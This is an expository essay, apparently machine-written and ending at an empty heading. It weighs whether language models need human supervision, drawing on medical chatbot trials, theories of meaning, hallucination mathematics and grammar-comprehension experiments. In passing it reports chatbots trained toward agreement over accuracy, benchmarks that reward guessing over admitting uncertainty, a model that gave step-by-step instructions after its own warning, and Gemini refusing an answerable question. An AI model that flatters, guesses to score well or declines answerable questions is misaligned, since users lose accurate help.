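# Should language models work without human supervision, given how they handle difficult language?

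## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer health questions, summarize news, translate statements and look for legal precedents. These tasks depend on handling language well, including what a speaker leaves unsaid. Models sometimes get the unsaid parts wrong, and their wrong answers read as smoothly as their correct ones. Some researchers and regulators conclude that a person should check the output. Others reply that newer models no longer make many of these mistakes, or that human checkers miss too many of them to justify the expense.

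### One headache, two wordings

Two people in a medical experiment described the same invented headache to a chatbot and got opposite advice. The symptoms pointed to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain that needs emergency treatment. For the experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to act out invented scenarios and choose a response on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. About three quarters could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

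KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), a public radio report, describes a participant who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" and was advised by the chatbot to go to the emergency room immediately. Another participant wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* pointed out that this advice could kill a patient with a bleed. Nobody knows why such a small change in wording altered the answer so much. The participants were not ill, so the danger was hypothetical.

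The model was not always at fault. Bean and his co-authors read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. A doctor would have asked for the rest. In other conversations the model made the mistake itself, for instance by giving too much weight to a single incidental term in the message. According to Nature Asia (2026), the team concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the trial used an older version and that the company had since corrected some of the problems.

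The trial recorded the exact wording, but no patient was injured in it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes real harm to a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in the hospital. His physicians never saw the chat, so the report does not include its wording. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide, which may well be a good answer for someone mixing a cleaning product. ChatGPT noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

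### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to text that people have actually written.

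That procedure favors true sentences over false ones only to the extent that true ones are easier to predict. A model learns grammar, tone and format thoroughly because they recur across millions of documents, but a particular fact may appear once or never. A legal citation, for example, has two party names, a volume, a page and a year. A model that has learned this pattern can produce a citation for a case that no court ever heard, and it will look exactly like a real one. A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal and business articles, describes models as "optimized to be plausible, not factual". TVOvermind's *The First Documented Case Of ChatGPT Poisoning* quotes a 2025 passage in which OpenAI researchers compared models to students who guess at hard exam questions instead of admitting uncertainty.

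Among people, fluent technical prose is decent evidence of knowledge, because it usually takes years of study to write it. Readers judge chatbots the same way, though fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot. Companies also refine their models with ratings from users, which can reward agreement over accuracy. "People like models that agree with them," the researcher Agrawal told Duke University School of Medicine. Many current products search the web or work through intermediate steps before answering, which gives the model better material to base its predictions on, but it still produces the final wording by prediction. Theorists disagree about whether training on text also leaves gaps in a model's grasp of meaning.

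### Kinds of difficult language

*Linguistic difficulty* is whatever makes a text hard to interpret correctly. "The nurse the doctor the patient liked called resigned" is grammatical English, but most readers lose track of who called whom. Models can also make errors on wording that people understand easily. In an MIT study reported by Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, researchers altered patients' messages in ways that had no clinical meaning, and the models' clinical accuracy in simulated conversations fell by roughly 7%. In follow-up work, then still under review, changes of style or tone did not affect physicians' judgment.

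*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model's failures fall on the items that people expect to be hard. When it is low, a supervisor cannot decide which passages to check by how hard they seem.

*Pragmatics* is the part of meaning that depends on context and the speaker's intention rather than on the words alone. In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) give the example of "it's nice out today", which can be an invitation, a contrast with yesterday's weather, or a joke about the rain. They add that models have little direct access to the surroundings that people use to tell which is meant. An *implicature* is something a speaker conveys without saying it. For example, someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" is declining it. Many implicatures depend on what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the apples are red" suggests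 that some are not, since a speaker who saw only red ones would have said "all".

*Reference* is the link between an expression and the person, thing or event it stands for. A Pashto-speaking refugee told US officials in interviews that she had gone through an event alone. Her written application mentioned other people, and a judge rejected her asylum claim over the discrepancy. Rest of World, a technology news site, reported that a crisis translator reviewed the papers and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we". The tool was not a chatbot, but the case shows that an error in a pronoun's reference can have serious consequences.

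A *presupposition* is something a sentence or question takes for granted, and it may be false. "When did the clinic cancel my appointment?" presupposes that the clinic cancelled it. In the Duke account, a user asked how to perform a medical procedure at home, which presupposes that a layperson can do it. The chatbot warned that only professionals should attempt the procedure, but then gave step-by-step instructions.

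*Factual care* means stating only what the evidence supports, distinguishing claims from facts, and saying when the answer is not known. If a newspaper reports that a minister denies taking a bribe, a careful summary keeps the word "denies" rather than stating that he took none. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source, such as an invented citation. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

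### Four ways to arrange supervision

*Human supervision* means any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop a model's output. Suppose a clinic uses a model to answer patients' messages. A patient writes that a terrible headache came on an hour ago, and the model produces advice to lie down in a dark room.

Under *review before release*, a nurse sees the patient's message and the draft reply together and can change the reply before the patient gets it. This is "human in the loop" in the strict sense. The Mondaq commentary calls it the only control that directly addresses the accuracy of a claim before the claim does damage, and also the slowest and most expensive.

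Under *review by exception*, the nurse sees only the outputs that a rule, a score or the model itself has flagged. A rule that looks for "worst headache" would miss "terrible headache". The model may also fail to flag its own mistake, because if it has wrongly classed the message as a migraine, it will probably class it as routine too.

*Monitoring after release* means that people audit samples, complaints or overall performance after the replies are sent. Auditors who compared a month of headache messages might notice the inconsistent advice, which a nurse handling one message at a time could easily miss. The clinic could then fix the system, but too late to help this patient.

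With *no supervision*, the reply goes straight to the patient and nobody checks it. Consumer health chatbots come close to this. ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, gives guidance directly to the public, according to Labmate Online's *Study raises patient safety concerns over ChatGPT Health’s emergency advice* (2026). OpenAI's terms for a related product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, require users to verify information and exercise professional judgment, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. A clinician may be able to do that, but lay users in the trial by Bean and colleagues filtered the models' suggestions very little. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users listed at the end.

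Actual deployments mix these arrangements. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) discusses a four-week trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that reduced some common conditions more than a waiting list did. The trial's researchers screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review all the messages Therabot sent. Because the trial tested the chatbot with these safeguards in place, its result doesn't show how well the chatbot would work alone.

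The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI use somewhat different terms for their approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Only "human-in-the-loop" comes close to matching one of the four arrangements, review before release.

### The argument for supervision

The case for supervision from language failures needs four premises:

1. Models fail on difficult language.
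2. The failures occur in real use, do harm, and come without a warning from the model.
3. Reviewers catch enough of them.
4. The harm that review prevents is worth what the review costs.

All four premises have to hold for the same task and roughly the same model. A poor test score from 2022 and a dangerous salt substitute do not justify checking every news summary that a 2026 model writes. If reviewers miss most errors, the case for review fails, but that does not justify letting the model work alone. Perhaps nobody should use it for that task. Moore and colleagues take a similar position on therapy, arguing that models should not replace therapists and discussing supporting roles instead.

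People urge supervision for other reasons, such as preventing misuse or stopping an agent (a model that acts through software tools) from exceeding its authority. Evidence of language failures doesn't settle whether those reasons are sound.

Theory gives reasons to expect language models to make certain errors with difficult language, and controlled tests count those errors. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, tested seven pragmatic phenomena in English. The largest models scored high, and their errors, like people's, tended to be literal readings. Models had more trouble where a speaker violated a social expectation. Further training can improve such scores, as *PragReST* (2026) shows by having a model compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said under other intentions. But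 each test item supplies only a short context, while a patient's message has a whole situation behind it. Results also become outdated quickly. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the salt question to four chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake, though he found their answers incomplete.

Audits and case reports provide evidence about failures in real use. In an audit, people count the errors in a defined set of outputs, which gives an error rate. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four assistants answered questions about the news and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented it. Such audits rarely track what readers did next. A case report does describe the consequences, but it lacks the total number of uses needed to calculate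 a rate. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents, so a collection of reports cannot show how common the incidents are.

A misreading can be harmless. Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice* describes a woman who meant to ask about taking two pills, but her Hindi came out as "both medicines". ChatGPT brought in a second painkiller from an earlier conversation, but its warning against the larger dose was still accurate.

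Evidence about human reviewers comes from experiments and workplace records. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects, out of those the reviewer sees. *Residual error* is the error that remains after review. If 10 replies in 100 are wrong and a nurse who reads all of them corrects 7, the detection rate is 70% and 3 wrong replies still go out. Experimenters can measure both exactly because they know which outputs are wrong, but their subjects may behave differently on a busy ward. Workplace records reflect real working pressure but include only the errors that somebody eventually found. Anyone interpreting either kind of evidence has to account for *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking for problems, because a machine produced it.

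Calculating whether human review is worth its cost requires a baseline. The Mondaq commentary notes that there is little documentation of how often, before AI, lawyers cited cases they had not fully read. The calculation also depends on what users would otherwise have. Robert Wachter, a physician at UC San Francisco, told KIOS that chatbot advice is "substantially better than nothing", and for many people nothing is the realistic alternative. In the United States, only 48% of those who need mental health care receive it, according to a figure that Moore and his co-authors cite. If a review requirement made a service too expensive to offer, the lost access would count against the requirement. Legal rules are also relevant as evidence of what lawmakers and professional bodies have decided, but those decisions may or may not rest on such a calculation.

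## Theoretical arguments about meaning and error

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean. If it is right, there is reason to expect models to fail on difficult language even before testing them. A separate line of statistical theory concerns how often a program that imitates text must produce false sentences, regardless of whether it understands meaning.

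### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller distinguish *form*, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech, from *meaning*, which they define as a relation between forms and something outside language. In conversation, that is the speaker's intent, and a listener understands an expression by recovering the intent from the expression and its context. A model trained only on text receives the forms but not what they relate to, so Bender and Koller conclude that it "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

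Bender's slides for the talk, included in the University of Washington's *Neural language models*, illustrate this with two thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never sees what any program does when it runs. A tester then gives the model a program and asks for the result. Bender uses the unfairness of this test to show that the training data lacked any record of what the machine is supposed to do with the code.

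In the other, two people, A and B, exchange messages while an octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen their world, but it learns the patterns well enough to answer in B's place. Chat about a sunset goes smoothly. When A announces a coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is a good reply. Then A, chased by a bear and armed only with a stick, asks what to do. Bender took the octopus's replies from GPT-2, an early model, and one of them was "You're not going to get away with this!" The octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. According to the slides, children learn a language by attending to the same things as the adults who talk to them, and television or radio alone is not enough.

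*Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) groups the octopus thought experiment with John Searle's older Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. On the traditional view, pragmatics builds on the literal meaning of words, so a machine that lacks literal meaning must lack pragmatics too. Gvoždiak doubts that the levels are so strictly ordered. He cites Reto Gubelmann, who holds that meaning rests on a community's norms for using language, and that those norms leave traces in text that a model could learn.

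Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, restated the argument as a problem of "impenetrable" reference. They suggest that a model may put words together correctly while the words remain black boxes to it, and they trace hallucinations to this. Their title gives impenetrable reference as the reason models do not comprehend language as people do. But the experiment asked three chatbots whether English sentences were grammatical. Some of the faulty sentences lacked a verb, which a reader can notice without knowing what a seamstress is, and which a model could miss for many reasons unrelated to reference. The claim about reference is therefore an interpretation added to the data. They are more careful in the text than in the title, calling the black-box account possible and denying that their results show models to be incapable of learning language in principle.

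### Replies to the argument from form

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though there is no object for either to refer to. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to objects. If stamps were made of glass or were larger than a house, people would still recognize them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to have them delivered. Their view, called conceptual role theory, is that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of that role.

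Text contains a good deal of information about how concepts relate to one another, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They cite experiments in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of color, meaning which colors lie close to one another. They concede that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They also argue that we can tell what a system means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data. If so, Bender and Koller can't infer that a model lacks meaning from the fact that it was trained only on text, and we can't assume that a fluent model has the right concepts.

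Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters and argue that it is surprisingly easy to achieve. They imagine Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. If Luke texts this claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. Luke knows nothing true and substantive about Peano, but his word still refers to him because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. Similarly, most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their words still refer to the right trees.

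A model's training text comes from the same community, so its words may inherit their reference in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community, and perhaps on whether it can intend, in some minimal sense, to use words as others do. They also discuss only whether the words refer, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Bender and Koller ask what a model can learn, so both pairs could be right. Dentella and her co-authors make the same point when they note that words with a real history may still mean nothing *for* the model.

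Luke's word refers to Peano, but his sentence is still false, which matters to anyone deciding whether to check a model's output. A model that wrote the same sentence would mislead its reader whether or not its words referred. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that models' words can refer, that would not make models any more accurate.

The argument from form also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Many current models train on images as well as text, and some on sound. Companies also refine them using user ratings, which carry some information about what people wanted. Dentella and her co-authors acknowledge both points, and all three chatbots they tested had been trained with human feedback. Bender accepts in her slides that a model trained on data that ties language to the world does not have to learn from form alone. The argument therefore does not cover such models, but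 this does not show that they have learned meaning. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgments better than text-only models do, but say that even the former lack much of what people know, including the goals that drive how speakers use words.

Researchers still disagree about whether a model trained only on text can understand language. In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that it could in some non-trivial sense. The same work cites Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is empirical and that studying models' internal representations will do more to answer it than thought experiments alone.

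### Why a model that imitates text makes errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why language models make errors, without taking a position on whether the models understand language. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They begin with a *base model*, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet been refined into an assistant. They divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

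Their central idea is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Imagine a test in which half the items are samples of real training text and the other half are strings picked at random from E. The task is to label each item valid or erroneous. Any base model can take this test: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous strings. The paper then proves that

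err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an erroneous string when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of items that the model gets wrong on the labeling test ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures *miscalibration*. Take all the strings that the model counts as valid, and compare how often the model produces one of them with how often one occurs in real text. δ is the difference.

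The proof considers two kinds of labeling mistake. If the model accepts an erroneous string, it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid strings, those strings make up some share of real text, and a well-calibrated model gives all rejected strings together about that share of its total probability. Each rejected string gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

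The version of the formula for questions and answers counts the valid and wrong responses to each question. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.005. If a model mislabeled 10% of test items and δ were 0.01, it would produce errors at least 18% of the time.

A second theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them, which a model can only memorize. On these facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. This figure is approximate because the full bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The term is nearly 12 percentage points with a million examples and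 half a point with a billion.

Other errors occur because a model is too simple for the task. In the paper's example, an old-fashioned *trigram* model predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" and cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If such sentences begin with "He" and "She" equally often, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence do not have this limit. Likewise, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

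These arguments do not prove that every chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and his co-authors say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The inequality does not rule this out, because such a program does not imitate ordinary text and so has a large δ. To get an error rate from the inequality, one must also supply its terms for a particular model and task. The results do not depend on a theory of meaning. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce.

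The framework judges an answer only against the question as written, a limitation that matters especially for pragmatics. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, the mistake doesn't count as an error. Neither does bad advice that results only from a user's incomplete message, a problem in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

### Why tests reward guessing

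Refinement could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of a date, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero, and this is still true when the model has a search engine but the search finds nothing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit.

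The proof about scoring is trivial, as the paper says. The paper also argues that such tests explain why hallucinations persist, but this is a further claim about what developers train their models to do, and the paper doesn't test it.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, award one point for a right answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns it q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average by answering.

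### From understanding to supervision

Whether a language model's output is worth checking depends on how often errors occur, how easily someone would notice them, and how much harm they do. Even if Bender and Koller are right that models understand nothing, that alone does not show that their output needs checking. People use pocket calculators, which understand nothing, without checking the results, and editors still read copy from reporters who understand English.

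A defender of the argument could answer that a calculator follows the same rules for every sum, while a language model that has handled a thousand messages well may fail on the next one if it is unlike the others, as the octopus did when the bear appeared. This is a fair reason to distrust good results on familiar cases, and the theorem about rare facts supports a similar conclusion. Together they suggest that a supervisor should first check unusual situations and facts that few documents mention, though only measurement can establish how often a given model fails on them.

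Theory also gives a reason to worry that supervisors will misread a model's output. In Bender and Koller's analysis, the octopus's replies seemed meaningful because A, an active listener, made sense of them. A nurse who reads a smooth draft may likewise supply a sensible meaning that the draft does not support. Experiments would have to test whether reviewers do this.

Errors vary too much in the harm they cause for one formula to cover them. A wrong birthday is a nuisance, and telling someone with a brain bleed to rest in a dark room can be fatal, but both count as one error in the inequality. Kalai and his co-authors say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and the users. A clinic could set its own confidence threshold and send every question below it to a nurse, which would be a form of review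 by exception. That works only if the model's confidence is reliable, and refinement can make it less so. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

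## Experiments on grammar and sentence comprehension

Grammar is a convenient starting point for comparing models with people, because linguists can write test sentences whose correct answers do not depend on who is speaking or why. They can give people and models the same sentences and count the errors. A group of researchers in Spain and Germany has done this since 2022 and reports that models perform worse than people. A group in the United States has studied much of the same material and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two groups disagree about how to question a model, and sometimes about which answers are right.

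### Yes or no on eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, all made by OpenAI. They asked each model whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct, and half of them were. Each sentence came up ten times in random order, so every model gave 800 answers. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, with each person judging only those on one of eight grammatical topics.

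Some items were hard for anyone because they used *center embedding*, in which one clause sits inside another, as in the sentence about the nurse, the doctor and the patient. One test item began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ended "was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because "the athlete" has no verb. Adding "won" after "spokesman" fixes it.

The models answered correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mostly answered yes. Davinci3 did so 89% of the time, so it accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones too. People did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. Such a model would have been little help as a proofreader, because a proofreader has to spot the ungrammatical sentences.

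Asking repeatedly didn't solve the problem. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 75% to 85%. The models leaned toward "yes" so consistently that taking the majority answer discarded some of their correct "no" answers.

The study addressed a scientific question: whether language models can serve as theories of human language, as some scholars had proposed. Dentella and her co-authors argued that a system that cannot tell possible sentences from impossible ones is a poor candidate. They did not examine whether people should check a model's work.

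### Verdicts or probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests both its knowledge of English grammar and its understanding of what "grammatically correct" means. Many fluent speakers cannot explain the grammatical rules they follow.

They therefore dropped the question and measured the probability that a model gives to a sentence. They paired each original sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test, which linguists call a *minimal pair*. A model passed if it gave the grammatical version the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every topic except center embedding, where people had scored only 47.1% in the original experiment. Difficulty concordance was fairly good on that construction, at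 least, because the models had trouble where people did.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key, which marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43% of the participants accepted sentences like it. The people and the models had also received different instructions. People pressed one of two keys, while the models could give any written response. When the models received the same instructions as the people, the bias toward yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the people.

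The original team answered in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models compared two. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, some probability cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they could find sorted 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models were asked directly. They also objected to the scoring, because Hu's team had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer from a model told to answer C for correct or N for incorrect.

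A longer reply, *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), repeated the cutoff test on 13 more models and got between 55% and 61%. It also narrowed the group's claim, saying that failing one task does not predict that a model will fail every other, just as a clock that shows the right time once a day may not be working.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cutoff would fail even for a model that had learned grammar well. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends both on how often people want to express its message and on whether they make a slip in expressing it. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of a slip, and K the number of different slips that are possible. Their equations then give approximately:

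P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(same message with one particular slip) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels, so comparing the two sentences isolates the grammar. If ε were 1% and K were 10, the correct sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But people talk about some things millions of times more often than others, so a faulty sentence about something common can easily be more probable than a correct sentence about something rare. For example, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", and people mostly talk about one moon.

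A model could therefore get every pair right even though no probability cutoff separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues predicted this poor separation and confirmed it with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Their result answers the argument from cutoffs well, but it does not show that probability measures grammar alone. A month earlier, in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) had compared the probabilities that eight models gave to ungrammatical sentences, rare sentences, and sentences that were odd in meaning or context. They concluded that differences in probability alone cannot reveal a model's knowledge of syntax.

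*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. The probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probabilities did, and their scores correlated only moderately with those probabilities. Models may therefore carry information about grammar that their sentence probabilities only partly reflect.

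Whatever the model has learned, a patient who writes to a clinic sees only its written answers, so those matter more to a supervisor than its probabilities do. The original team therefore chose the more relevant measurement when they tested written answers. Their question was still strange, since few people ask a chatbot whether a sentence is missing a verb.

*Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) has a similar limitation. The researchers asked models to pick out the nouns, phrases and clauses in newspaper sentences. GPT-3.5 averaged 37.5 for word types, 4.0 for phrases and 0.0 for clauses, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed and wrong answers. A person who had forgotten school grammar might also do badly on clauses and still understand the newspaper. Gemini scored close to zero overall, and the researchers found that it often wrongly flagged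 the requests as harmful.

### Who was read to

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024), the original team replaced grammar judgments with questions about what a text means. They wrote 40 short items using common verbs and people's names, with no negation or pronouns. Seven models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Falcon, Mixtral and Gemini) answered each question three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. The team tested Gemini in February 2024 and the others in December 2023. For comparison, 400 native speakers each answered half of the questions, also three times.

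One item pairs the sentence "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" with the question of whether Franck was read to. The answer is yes, both because John read to him and because he read to himself. Gemini replied that it was impossible to say for sure, and that John might have read only to Anthony while Franck happened to be present. The reply also included a question about what John was reading.

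The sentence already rules out the first suggestion, and the reading material makes no difference. Yet the reply is orderly and sounds cautious. The model declined to answer even though it had all the information it needed, which is a different fault from inventing a fact. Nobody tested whether a reader would notice this or what they would do next.

ChatGPT-4 got 83% of its answers right. Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and the other four models were at or below chance. As a group, the seven models did not differ significantly from chance, but this average matters little to someone using only one of them, such as a hospital that had bought ChatGPT-4. People did much better than the models overall, and 51 of the people tested made no mistakes.

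The models did better when asked for one word, partly because Dentella and colleagues scored only the first relevant part of each of those replies. A model that correctly said "yes" and then added something false still got credit. This scoring was generous for a test of comprehension and would be too generous for a test of a health chatbot, because users read the whole reply.

Half of the questions had "no" as the target answer, but some of those answers are debatable. For the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", one question is whether Molly was kissed. The target answer is "no", but nothing in the text rules out that someone kissed her. A reader who answered "it doesn't say" would be taking care with the facts. If a nurse asked whether a patient had an allergy, "no" and "the record doesn't say" could lead to different treatment.

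The test items are also unlike anything people normally write. Some name five people in two sentences about who kissed or hugged whom. They can show that a model loses track of who did what, but they don't measure how often it would make errors in a discharge letter or a news summary, or how much harm those errors would cause.

### Asking the same question again

If a chatbot gives different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. The Dentella group measured this inconsistency by counting oscillations and deviations. An *oscillation* is an answer that differs from the one just before it. A *deviation* is an instance of the less frequent answer. Ten answers that alternate between yes and no contain nine oscillations and five deviations. Five yeses followed by five noes also contain five deviations, but only one oscillation. In the 2023 experiment, the models averaged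 1.84 deviations per ten answers.

In the 2025 study that attributed models' errors to "impenetrable reference", Dentella and colleagues tested whether larger models answer more consistently. In September 2023, they gave Bard and ChatGPT-4 the 40 sentences on four topics that had troubled earlier models, and compared the answers with their existing results for ChatGPT-3.5 and for people. ChatGPT-4 got 80.3% right and people 76.1%. ChatGPT-4 outscored people only on the grammatical sentences, where it got 93.5% right. People did better on the ungrammatical ones, where ChatGPT-4's overall score implies it got about 67% right.

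ChatGPT-4's answers were slightly less stable than people's. An answer differed from the previous one 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. The difference in deviations (1.03 in ten compared with 0.81) was small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT-4 was less stable than people on the ungrammatical sentences and more stable on the grammatical ones. The team had already put its materials online, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

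A clinic could use review by exception, asking a model each question three times and sending the case to a nurse whenever the answers disagreed. This check would miss errors that the model repeats all three times. In the comprehension experiment, Gemini gave the same answer all three times on 80% of items, but that answer was often wrong.

Rakshit, Hu, Mahowald and Goldberg later re-examined the comprehension test but chose not to compare the stability of people and models. They argue that a model's stability depends largely on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next token. They set it to zero, which removes most of the variation. They also suspect that the models in the original test had access to their earlier answers and treated a repeated question as a cue to change them.

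These are sound reasons not to treat instability as proof that a model lacks understanding. They matter less to someone using a chatbot at its ordinary settings, who gets inconsistent answers either way. A lower temperature would make the answers more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

### The 2026 re-examination

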